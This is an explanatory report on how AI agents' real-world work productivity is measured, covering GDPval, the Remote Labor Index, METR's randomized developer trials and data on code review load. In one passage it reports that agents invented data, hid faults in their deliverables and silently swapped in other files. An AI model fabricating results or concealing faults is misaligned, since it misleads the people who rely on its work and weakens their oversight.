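No one has graded the same deliverables by both methods, so this explanation is an inference. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out server programming, which agents are probably better at than animation, and GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on proprietary software, extensive tacit knowledge or communication with other people. Because both samples are selective, neither 6% nor 85% is an estimate of how much paid computer work GPT-5.5 could do.

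### People and agents on the same tasks

Finished deliverables don't show how an agent produced them, so for *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded people and agents doing the same 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. Three professionals hired through Upwork did each task with whatever software they liked. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source agent OpenHands, running either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.

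The agents wrote programs for nearly everything, even for visual work such as designing a logo, while people mostly worked by eye in ordinary applications. The agents took 88.3% to 96.6% less time than the average person and cost 90.4% to 96.2% less.

The agents' work was worse, however, and they often concealed its faults. Some agents invented data to produce a plausible result. Others could not read the files they were given, so they used a web research tool to find different files and worked from those. An invented number is harder to notice than a blank cell, so someone has to check the agent's sources as well as its results, and the reported speeds don't include that checking. The models are old, and 16 tasks are too few to show how often agents fabricate data, but GPT-5.5's bathroom picture is a more recent case of similar behaviour.

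The recordings also showed people using AI in a quarter of the human activities studied. People were 24.3% more efficient when they used it within their normal way of working, but 17.7% slower when they handed work over to it, largely because they had to check and debug the results. Wang and colleagues did not assign people to these ways of working, so the difference may partly reflect which tasks people chose to hand over.

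### Occupations with few benchmarks

Most agent benchmarks cover a much narrower range of work than either of these two. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) compared 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the US government's catalogue of 1,016 occupations. GPT-5 matched a sample of the tasks to fields of work and skills, and its agreement with human annotators was about 90% in a check of 90 examples.

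The tasks are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Part of this imbalance is unavoidable, because many people do physical jobs that a software agent can't attempt. But few of the tasks come from other fields where people work mostly on computers.

| Field | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
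| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal work | 70% | 0.3% |

The study attributes the imbalance to researchers' preference for fields where they can state a task clearly and check the answer easily. If so, that preference keeps whole occupations out of benchmarks, as well as messy tasks. Managers, for example, often have ambiguous objectives, and it may take months to find out whether a decision was right.

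GDPval had the broadest coverage of any benchmark in the study, with examples in 48% of the fields and 59% of the skills. The Remote Labor Index covered only 22% and 17%, but Wang and colleagues had just nine of its projects because most are private. A field counts as covered if a benchmark has at least one example from it, so these percentages don't measure how well the examples represent the field.

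### Revision, errors and continuing work

Neither benchmark lets a client ask for changes, although the professionals who did the original freelance projects may have revised their work after client feedback. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require direct contact with clients, and GDPval gives the model one request and no conversation. A single attempt may therefore understate what an agent could deliver after feedback, as it may in maintainers' code reviews. The Center for AI Safety found that criticism from a second agent improved the results. A client could easily point out a missing file but would find it harder to explain how to make an amateurish animation look professional. An acceptance rate also omits the time clients spend giving feedback.

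Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much time AI saves once its work is checked. GPT-5 produced its deliverables 90 times faster than the experts, but an expert took 109 minutes on average to review one, compared with 404 minutes to do the task by hand. If an expert reviews each result and redoes the task whenever the model's version is worse, the process is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. With GPT-4o, it is slower. GPT-5.5's deliverables were at least as good as the experts' 84.9% of the time, so the same calculation gives about 2.3 times, if its speed and review time are the same as GPT-5's. Perfect deliverables would raise this only to 3.6 times, because someone would still have to review them.

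This estimate leaves out the cost of serious mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. About 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables, or nearly 2% of all its deliverables, were rated catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. By the paper's figures, using GPT-5 with review saves about $55 on a task that costs $361. If reviewers missed every catastrophic error, an average loss of about $3,000 per error would cancel the saving. Careful reviewers would catch many of these errors, but the professional who signs the work remains responsible for the rest. GDPval's score doesn't reflect how serious an error is, because it counts a dangerous answer and a slightly weaker one each as a single loss.

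A fixed set of past projects can also become less representative as the market changes. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services is shifting as AI use grows. If clients stop hiring people for jobs that AI does well, the remaining freelance work will be harder for agents than the 2025 sample. A rising score on that sample would then overstate how much of the current market agents could take over.

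Both benchmarks also treat each task as a separate job. A bookkeeper closing October's accounts has to follow the decisions made for September's and explain any departure from them. Testing this would require a series of linked jobs in which early mistakes carry over into later ones. Agents have had trouble with consistency even within one project. In 14.8% of the failures that Scale Labs classified, parts of the deliverable contradicted each other, such as 3D views that showed different designs for the same house.

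## Randomized trials with experienced developers

GDPval estimates that GPT-5 makes professionals 1.12 times as fast, assuming they give every task to the model and redo the failures by hand. In practice, people choose when to use AI, reword requests that went wrong, and repair part of the result. A randomized trial captures these habits by randomly assigning each task to allow or prohibit AI, then comparing how long the two groups of tasks take.

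### The trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR ran with 16 developers of large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects were ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

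Each developer listed tasks that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, each taking up to about two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether they could use generative AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When it was not allowed, they could still search the web. Developers recorded their screens, submitted the code for the project's normal review, made the changes the reviewer wanted and reported their total working time.

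The developers listed the tasks before the coin toss, so they could not make AI look productive by splitting one job into several. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with this equation:

log *T* = *α* + *β* *A* + *δ* log *F* + *ε*

Here *T* is the time a task took, and *A* is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not. *F* is the developer's forecast for the task without AI, a proxy for its difficulty, and *ε* is the remaining variation. The proportional change in time, *e*^*β* − 1, was +19%, so tasks took longer when developers could use AI. Comparing average times directly gives an increase of 34%, but the AI group had slightly harder tasks by chance (developers had forecast 116 minutes without AI for those, against 106 for the others), and the equation corrects for this.

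METR (2026) later reported a confidence interval for the slowdown of 2% to 39%. The lower end is close to zero, and a method that also accounts for chance in which developers took part gave a somewhat wider interval. The slowdown is therefore less certain than the absence of a large time saving, since a saving of 20% or more lies far outside the interval.

The estimate also measures the effect of allowing developers to use AI, whether or not they used it. In 16.4% of the AI-allowed tasks whose recordings METR analysed in detail, the developer didn't use AI.

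### Believed and measured savings

Becker and colleagues compared the result with the developers' beliefs and with forecasts from 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts. The experts knew the study's design and could earn money for accurate forecasts.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economics experts | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers, before the work | −24% |
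| Developers, after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The developers forecast that a task taking 100 minutes without AI would take 76 minutes with it. Based on the measured effect, it would take 119 minutes, over 50% longer than they expected.

The developers ranked the tasks fairly well but overestimated the time AI would save across the whole range. Their forecasts for tasks with AI had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times, slightly higher than for tasks without it. They could also tell which tasks suited AI. They did not slow down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and the slowdown grew as the expected saving shrank.

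One likely reason is that a developer does each task only once, with or without AI, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way. Developers may also mistake less effort for less time. Some said that working with AI took less effort, although others noticed no difference. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor, which could be sensible even for someone who knows it is slower.

People can also underestimate the benefit. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types, in which participants wrote a simple web server in JavaScript as fast as they could. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that those with Copilot finished 56% faster (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%) but thought they had gained only about 35%. Self-reports can therefore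 err in either direction, so reducing them all by a fixed percentage will not correct them. This matters for surveys such as one from May 2026, in which 349 technical workers reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times. METR itself doubts that the gain was so large.

### Explanations for the slowdown

A slowdown is odd when using AI is optional, because developers who knew that AI would slow down a task could do it without AI, and the average effect should then be no worse than about zero. Over-optimism about AI is therefore part of the explanation. Becker and colleagues examined 21 factors and include it among the five that probably contributed to the slowdown.

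Two of the other factors are the developers' familiarity with their tasks and their tacit knowledge of the project, which the AI lacked. Developers lost more time when using AI on kinds of task they already knew well and on tasks they could do from memory. On unfamiliar work, AI sometimes helped a lot. One developer, new to a feature of the version-control program Git, thought that AI had saved three hours. Another example, which concerned tacit knowledge, was a line that had to stay in the code because of an unusual case of backwards compatibility. The model could not have learned this from the code.

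The remaining two are the size of the projects and the AI's unreliability. Developers accepted less than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% of them said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw everything away and wrote the solution by hand. (Screen recordings show where the time went in more detail, and the next section takes them up.)

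One participant's experience combines several of these factors. This developer was the only active maintainer of a million-line project that imitates a web browser in JavaScript, and did 19 tasks for the trial, nine of them with AI allowed. One was to write many tests. The agent had plenty of examples in neighbouring folders but kept ignoring their conventions, such as a link to the bug each test covers. A better prompt produced three or four good tests in a row before the agent went wrong again. The developer had forecast an hour, and the task took 4 hours 20 minutes. The developer found steering the agent more fun than typing similar tests by hand, but in hindsight didn't think it was faster. Forecasts were also wrong on tasks without AI, so a single overrun is weak evidence that AI slowed the work, but the account does illustrate how slow work can feel fast.

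Becker and colleagues also checked whether flaws in the experiment could have produced the slowdown. It survived each of these checks.

| Possible flaw | Check | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Developers misreported their times | Use the length of the screen recordings | 25%, against 24% from reported times on the same tasks |
| Some had to switch to an unfamiliar editor | Include only developers with similar editors in both conditions | 24% |
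| Developers left tasks unfinished | Include only developers who completed all their assigned tasks | 21% |
| Some tasks had not yet been through review | Assume an hour of later revisions in one condition and none in the other | 14% to 23% |
| METR randomized 25 early tasks differently | Exclude them | 20% |

The effect of ten of the 21 factors on the slowdown remains unclear. For instance, developers may have done more on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour with it, but this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.16), and more code isn't necessarily more work done. Developers who thought AI had led them to expand their tasks also slowed down less than the others, while this explanation predicts they would slow down more. Comparisons within such a small sample are weak evidence, and Becker and colleagues call their analysis of the factors speculative.

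### Few developers, little practice and old models

Sixteen people are a small sample, even though about three-quarters of them individually slowed down. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* reanalyzes the trial's data and estimates what a repeat might find if the effect of AI varied from study to study as much as effects do in medicine and economics. The estimates range from a 55% decrease in time to a 193% increase, with a 66% to 79% probability that the average effect is a slowdown. The range is wide largely because of the variation borrowed from those other fields, so it reveals little about how well METR measured these 16 developers, but it is a good reason not to apply the 19% slowdown to anyone else.

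Critics also pointed out that only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. METR had given them basic training, and those with earlier experience slowed down about as much as those without. The slowdown also didn't fade over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. One developer with more than 50 hours of experience saved roughly 25% of their time, which suggested that skill might take longer to build. But a second developer, who had slowed down, later told METR that they had understated their experience and had in fact used Cursor for over 100 hours. With both developers counted, the estimated effect for experienced users is about zero, though two people are too few to settle the question. The participant with the browser project thought the agent was easy enough to learn and instead blamed its unreliability and the size of the codebase.

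The age of the models is a more serious limitation. The developers mostly used models that were among the best at the time, but they did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, before Claude Opus 4 came out. Reanalyzing the data can't show what effect later models would have had.

Weak models can't be the whole explanation, though, because trials with even weaker ones found gains. Becker and colleagues list several of these trials. In field experiments by Cui and colleagues (2025), professional developers produced 26% more output, and in one by Gambacorta and colleagues (2024), output rose 55%. Both studies involved experienced people doing their normal work with models weaker than GPT-4. Paradis and colleagues (2024) found a 21% speedup at a company, but on an artificial task.

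Cui and colleagues counted pull requests, Gambacorta and colleagues counted lines of code, and METR measured time on tasks fixed in advance. Developers can produce more pull requests or lines of code without getting more done, by splitting changes into smaller pieces or accepting wordier code. METR's measure avoids this problem but misses any benefit from taking on extra work. The settings also differed. In the Copilot trial, programmers wrote a web server, a small, self-contained program of a kind that appears often in training data, and they had no existing project that they knew better than the AI did. Less experienced programmers also gained more in that trial, a pattern that a later section examines. These results are compatible with METR's if AI helps most where people have the least context to contribute.

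### The follow-up with newer tools

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories, some smaller and newer than those in the first trial. METR again let the developers choose the tasks and then randomized them. In METR's results below, a negative number means that AI saved time.

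| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new confidence intervals include zero, but the evidence of a change from the first trial is stronger. If the two estimates are independent, the ratio of returning developers' time with AI to their time without it was about 31% lower than the ratio in the first trial, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 50%. This compares the ten developers who chose to return with all 16 from the first trial, so better AI may not account for all of the change.

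The new developers seem to have gained less from AI than the returning group, even though their projects were smaller and newer. They should have gained more if large, mature projects were part of the reason AI was unhelpful in the first trial. The intervals overlap so much that the difference may be chance, but the follow-up doesn't support project size and maturity as part of the explanation.

METR considers the new data an unreliable guide to how much AI now helps, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from it. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave them less reason to accept that condition. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours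 but that would take 20 hours without it.

### The effect of withheld tasks

To see how this biases the estimate, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. With AI, eight of them would take 96 minutes each, and the other two, which suit AI very well, would take 30 minutes each.

| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten tasks | 1,000 min | 828 min | −17% |
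| The eight tasks submitted to the trial | 800 min | 768 min | −4% |

If the developer withholds the two best tasks for fear of having to do them without AI, the trial will on average show a saving of 4%, though the true figure is 17%. Randomization makes the two groups of submitted tasks comparable, but it can't correct this error because it happens after the developer has withheld those tasks. Adding more tasks selected the same way would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

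The bias depends on developers knowing which tasks AI will speed up, and the first trial suggests that they do. On average they greatly overestimated how much AI would help, but it slowed them down least on the tasks where they expected it to help most.

The same reasoning applies to people. If the heaviest users of AI stay away, the trial measures developers who gain less from it. Unfinished work probably adds to the bias, because some developers were less likely to complete tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one completed none of them. If they gave up on the longest ones, the remaining tasks would make work without AI seem faster than it is.

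All these effects hide savings, so METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true benefit for these developers. It also believes, partly from talking to them, that AI was speeding them up more in early 2026 than a year before. METR notes that only a minority of developers and tasks were missing, which limits the bias, but the bias can still be large if the missing tasks are long. If a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and one that AI cuts from 20 hours to two, the total falls from 38 hours to 20. The whole saving comes from the long task, which is the one the developer would withhold.

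Other problems make the bound less reliable. Developers who ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent ran, found it hard to say how long a task had taken. The recorded time could be too long or too short, depending on whether they counted the waiting. Some also said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote.

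The hours saved on a withheld task may also overstate the benefit of AI. A developer might never have started a 20-hour job without AI because the result was worth only five hours of effort. Finishing it in two hours appears to save 18, but the benefit is closer to three. In a May 2026 note, METR therefore separates the gain on the tasks people did before, the gain on the tasks they do now, and the gain in value. A trial that fixes tasks in advance can't measure all three, particularly when people choose different tasks because they have an agent.

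### A fixed task and two models

Studies can get around developers' reluctance to work without AI by not asking them to do so. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes estimating once how long a set of tasks would take an unaided person, then timing people on them with each new model. A round of 50 tasks that each take a person with AI an hour would cost around $10,000. The method's weakness is its reliance on the estimate for unaided work. In the proposal's example, a basic JavaScript interpreter might take 80 hours without AI, and any error in that guess would also make the measured speedup wrong.

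METR has piloted a different solution. *Notas de investigación*, the Spanish edition of its research notes, describes a study published on 30 November 2026 in which all participants did the same task with AI and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active human time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model (training an existing model further). This design prevented participants from holding back tasks and did not require them to give up AI altogether.

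One way to compare the groups is to measure how soon people with the newer model reach the level that the others reach after eight hours. If they reached it in four, they would be twice as fast, but the ratio depends on the level chosen for comparison. Improvements to a script tend to get harder to find, so the last few hours may add little. Two groups could then finish with scripts that run at nearly the same speed, even though one group reached the other's final level hours earlier.

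The comparison also doesn't show whether either model made people faster than they would have been without AI. If Opus 4.6 had slowed people down on this task, a group that was faster with Fable 5 could still have been slower than one with no AI. That seems unlikely, because the task suits agents unusually well. It has one numerical target, the running time, which a person or agent can measure after every change. It doesn't require guessing what a maintainer would accept or remembering why an odd line of code exists. A trial like this can show whether newer models help more on such work, but the developers in the first trial lost time on work with almost the opposite properties.

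### A horizon of hours and a slowdown in the same year

METR estimated that the best models' 50% time horizon grew from about 40 minutes (o1, December 2024) to between two and three hours (GPT-5, August 2025). Its developer trial took place between those dates and used tasks that averaged two hours. If agents could complete such tasks alone about half the time, it seems strange that they slowed developers down.

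Becker, who worked on both studies, has given a talk about this. A write-up by AI Engineer attributes the difference to one study measuring an agent completing tasks alone and the other measuring developers using AI in their existing work. Some figures from earlier sections show how much of the gap this can explain.

The two studies count hours differently. METR's horizon uses the times of people who are new to a project, and on its internal requests such people took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. A two-hour task for a maintainer might therefore be a 10-hour task on the horizon's scale, even at the bottom of that range. With a two-hour horizon and the slope used before, the predicted success rate is then not 50% but

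σ(0.6 × log₂(2/10)) ≈ 20%

At a factor of 18, it would be about 8%. Those factors come from requests that took maintainers 20 minutes or less, and the gap is probably smaller on longer jobs, where an outsider's time to get started matters less. So 20% may be too low, but 50% is almost certainly too high.

A task also counts as done in a horizon measurement when its result passes an automated check. In METR's 2025 review of agent-written code, submissions that passed the tests still needed further work, taking about a third of the original working time, before they were ready to merge. On a two-hour task, a success would therefore save 80 minutes rather than 120. At a 20% success rate, the average saving would be 16 minutes per task, so 39 minutes of instructing, waiting and checking per task would produce the measured 19% slowdown.

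In this illustrative example, a higher success rate can quickly turn a slowdown into a speedup. If the success rate rises to 60% and the 39 minutes stay the same, the average saving becomes 48 minutes and the task takes about 7% less time than without AI.

Going from 20% to 60% takes an eightfold increase in the horizon, or three doublings. At the rates METR estimated in January 2026, that would take 9 to 13 months if horizons on this kind of work grow as fast as on METR's benchmark tasks. The follow-up began six months after the first trial and continued into a period of much stronger models, so this calculation would roughly predict a small speedup. A larger speedup would also fit if agents have also become quicker to instruct and check. The follow-up's missing tasks make it impossible to tell which is right.

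## Time records of supervision, review and waiting

In the last example, a hypothetical developer spends 39 minutes of each two-hour task instructing an agent, waiting for it and checking its work. Part of this overhead is directly visible in screen recordings from METR's first trial, in which developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI.

### Screen recordings from the first trial

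Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of video by hand, in steps of about ten seconds. They excluded tasks with cheating, faulty recordings or a large mismatch between the video and the developer's reported time. This left 84 hours from 74 tasks, including 44 tasks where AI was allowed. The labels distinguished writing code, testing and debugging, reading or searching, managing the programming environment, prompting an AI, waiting for it, reviewing its output, and idling or doing something else.

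When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting for the AI. Prompting and somewhat more idle time accounted for the rest of the change.

On a task that takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, those shares come to about 11 minutes of review and cleanup and 5 minutes of waiting. These 16 minutes don't fully account for the 19 extra minutes, and the gap is larger if AI saved time on writing and searching. Prompting and idling presumably account for some of the remainder. The labels may also understate the time spent checking AI output, because time spent hunting for a bug in AI-written code could count as testing and debugging.

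Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. They often read, tested or edited a suggestion before rejecting it, then tried another prompt or undid the changes. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and all said they had to modify it.

Waiting bothered some developers more than others. One said that larger changes took the AI a couple of minutes, while another never waited more than about 20 seconds. One used Twitter while waiting, which suggests that a short wait can turn into a longer break.

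### When delegation saves time

The break-even rule given earlier is more useful with the overhead split into its parts. If the person does the task by hand whenever the result is unusable, delegation saves time on average when

*i* + *w* + *r* < *p* × *H*

Here *i* is the time spent writing instructions, *w* is idle waiting time and *r* is review time. *H* is the time the task takes by hand, and *p* is the chance that the result is usable.

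A 60-minute task might need 5 minutes of instruction, 10 of waiting and 15 of review if it is delegated. That is 30 minutes of overhead, so delegation saves time on average if *p* is above 50%. At 80%, the expected total is 30 + 0.2 × 60 = 42 minutes, which saves 18. At 40%, it is 66 minutes, 6 more than doing the task by hand from the start.

When a 5-minute task needs 3.5 minutes of review, even with no time spent on instructions, the agent must succeed more than 70% of the time for delegation to save time. One minute of instructions raises the threshold to 90%, and with a minute and a half, delegation can't save time even if the agent never fails. Agents are most reliable on short tasks, but reviewing a change on those tasks takes nearly as long as making it.

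*H* depends on the person as well as the task. METR's contractors took many times as long as maintainers on the same requests, so an agent that slows a maintainer down could still save a newcomer time, provided the newcomer can judge the result.

Long tasks have a different problem. The table applies METR's formula to an agent with a two-hour time horizon, which is close to the rough October estimate for OpenAI's internal research tasks.

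| Time by hand | Chance of success | Most overhead that still saves time | As a share of the time by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% | 4.7 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 65% | 39 minutes | 65% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 1.9 hours | 23% |
| 32 hours | 8% | 2.7 hours | 8% |

The most overhead a person can take on before delegating stops saving time barely grows between the last two rows, although there is four times as much work to review. In GDPval, experts took about 27% as long to review a result as to do the task by hand. At that ratio, delegating the one-hour task would leave 23 minutes for instructions and waiting, while for the eight-hour task, review alone would take more time than delegating saves.

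The rule sets the allowance too low when a failed attempt leaves something useful. If repairing a failure takes half as long as doing the task by hand, the allowance for a one-hour task at 50% success rises from 30 minutes to 45.

An agent that has failed a task once is more likely to fail it again, so starting again is less likely to work than it seems, unless the person has found out what went wrong and can change the instructions.

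The rule also assumes that review catches every unusable result. In the 60-minute example at 80% success, skipping review saves 15 minutes of reading and an average of 12 minutes of redoing failed work. But one result in five is then faulty, so skipping review loses time overall if a fault later takes up more than 135 minutes on average. The person delegating may still find skipping review worthwhile if someone else has to deal with the fault.

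### Several agents at once

Waiting wastes little time if the person can do something useful in the meantime. Suppose instruction and review take 15 minutes per task and the agent runs for 45. A person who waits spends an hour on each attempt, so delegating a one-hour task can never save time. If they work on other things while the agent runs, they spend only 15 minutes, and delegating saves time on average once the chance of success exceeds 25%.

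The person's attention then becomes the limit. Each of these tasks takes 15 minutes of the person's time every hour, so four agents fill the hour, even if every result is usable and switching between tasks takes no time. A fifth agent would only add to the queue of work waiting for review. Failures reduce the number of agents the person can supervise, because the person has to redo the failed tasks.

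The developer who maintained the browser project in METR's trial later suggested writing detailed descriptions of all nine of his AI-allowed tasks and running an agent on each. It wouldn't matter if one agent spent half an hour searching folders, because he would be reviewing the others' code.

Many waits are too short for the user to turn to other work. Latent Space, citing Anthropic's data on its coding agent Claude Code, reports that the median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Someone who wants to leave an agent alone for longer has to give it a bigger job, which usually needs fuller instructions. New users let Claude Code proceed without approving each action about 20% of the time. Experienced users do so more than half the time, but they also interrupt it almost twice as often. Instead of routinely approving actions, they seem to step in when something looks wrong.

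Parallel work also makes the time per task ambiguous. If a developer runs three tasks side by side from nine until noon, each task has taken three hours by the clock, but the developer has worked three hours in total. Counting three hours for each task would make the work done with AI appear to take three times as long as it did. Dividing the time equally would hide which task needed the most attention. METR (2026) encountered this problem in its follow-up trial.

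One alternative METR lists is to assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. Researchers could then compare total output without dividing hours between tasks. But this design needs more developers to detect the same effect, and even fewer people might agree to take part if they could have to do all their work without AI.

### Transcripts from METR's staff

METR (2026) has also tried to estimate time savings without asking anyone to give up AI. Amy Deng analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. For each person and day, she calculated

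time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI

Deng used GPT-4o to summarize long transcripts and GPT-5 to estimate how long an experienced engineer who knew the context would have needed to produce the successful output without AI. She told GPT-5 to ignore failed work, abandoned work and effort spent managing agents. For the time spent with AI, she counted each ten-minute window in which the person typed at least one message, and counted it once even if several agents were running.

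The factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13 once Deng allowed for variation between days. The table gives the central estimate for each person.

| Staff member | Average agents at once, excluding subagents | Hours with Claude Code per active day | Time savings factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 11.3 | 11.62 |
| B | 1.52 | 4.1 | 6.34 |
| C | 1.40 | 3.9 | 5.08 |
| F | 1.26 | 3.2 | 3.15 |
| E | 1.19 | 3.0 | 3.33 |
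| D | 1.17 | 2.0 | 3.90 |
| G | 1.05 | 1.3 | 2.11 |

People who ran more agents at once tended to have higher factors. Staff member A often had more than ten terminal sessions open and wrote detailed plans and instructions for checking the work, so some agents could run alone for one to three hours or more. But ranking the seven people by agents run at once gives the same order as ranking them by hours of use, so the comparison can't separate the effect of running agents in parallel from the effect of using them more.

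Taken literally, A's figures mean that A completes about 130 hours of an experienced engineer's work every day. Deng treats the factor as a soft upper bound on the real gain.

- People do things with AI that they would not otherwise have done. In one staff member's sample of eight pull requests, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. The most extreme session had a factor of 196, for an evaluation of 23 software tools that took two messages and would supposedly have taken 13 hours by hand. Few people would have spent 13 hours on it.
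- The transcripts leave out work for which people did not use Claude Code. If a researcher codes for four hours at a factor of 4 and spends four hours in meetings, the day contains 20 hours' worth of work, a gain of 2.5 times. If the researcher's day without AI would have been half coding and half meetings, AI shortens it only from eight hours to five, a gain of 1.6 times.
- The judge probably overestimates the time without AI. It tends to assume success when someone leaves a session without complaining, and it misses progress that a later session undoes. Staff also specialize, so they would have been faster than a typical engineer. When Deng asked several of them for their own estimates, every answer was below the calculated factor.

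The judge's estimates were usually within a factor of two to three of human ones, but Deng had only 34 human estimates to compare them with. The bound is "soft" because, for example, someone could gain even more from AI on work outside Claude Code, though Deng thinks that is unlikely for these seven.

Counting time in ten-minute windows can also overstate or understate the time people spend. Half an hour spent reading an agent's code without typing counts as no time, and a colleague's review doesn't count at all, while a single short message counts as ten minutes. The method could therefore miss a good deal of the review time that limits parallel work.

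Epoch AI has used language-model judges in a similar way on the code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It also treats the result as an upper bound, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses company records to examine what happens to reviews across a company when developers write more code. It follows 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on its commercial AI coding tools.

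Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. AI may not explain all of the increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months, and their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been. Two stricter methods gave increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think those methods understate an effect that grows with use, but developers chose when and how much to use AI, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

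Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. This pattern fits METR's first trial, where developers on old projects slowed down, better than the follow-up, where developers on newer projects gained little.

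The review process changed much more.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a comment written by a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. If the percentages refer to the same period, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, and roughly nine times as many went through without any human review. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers therefore seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, with most of the extra load going to quick approvals and AI tools.

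AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjustment for size. They also drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of review. He and colleagues attribute the delay to limited review capacity rather than extra rework. However, the comparison relies on the company's own label for AI-authored work, and the AI-authored changes may have been more complicated in ways that size doesn't capture.

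He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat. The fall from 91% to 85% is small, but it means the share of unmerged pull requests rose by two-thirds. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging an AI-authored change. These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But many defects, outages and maintenance problems don't lead to reverts, and someone has to notice a fault before reverting it. If people read less of the code, a steady revert rate could partly reflect less scrutiny.

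### Automated and skipped review

The company's records show that AI reviewers can cover most pull requests, but they don't show whether those reviewers find the faults a person would have found. The lenient AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and the overconfident code reviewers described earlier are reasons for caution, although a company's tools may do better if they can run tests. A fair test would have people and AI tools review the same changes independently, and would count the faults each missed.

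*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that open-source projects closed most pull requests that people made with AI without an explicit review. About two-thirds of these pull requests came from people who did not own any of the code concerned. Projects approved these outsiders' contributions faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the reverse of the pattern for human-only work. This is worrying because outsiders are the least likely to know a project's unwritten requirements. But a maintainer can read a change without leaving a record, so the lack of an explicit review doesn't prove that nobody read it.

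Faster merging doesn't necessarily mean carelessness either. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from all five agents it studied merged faster on average than human ones, and those from four of the five drew more comments. The faster merging may be because agents get smaller and better-defined tasks. He et al. compared changes by the same author and adjusted for size, which may be why they found a delay instead.

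*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organizations, including 179 prominent AI developers. Throughout the period studied, people other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with detectable AI use. This gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so it probably comes from a small number of people who submit many changes.

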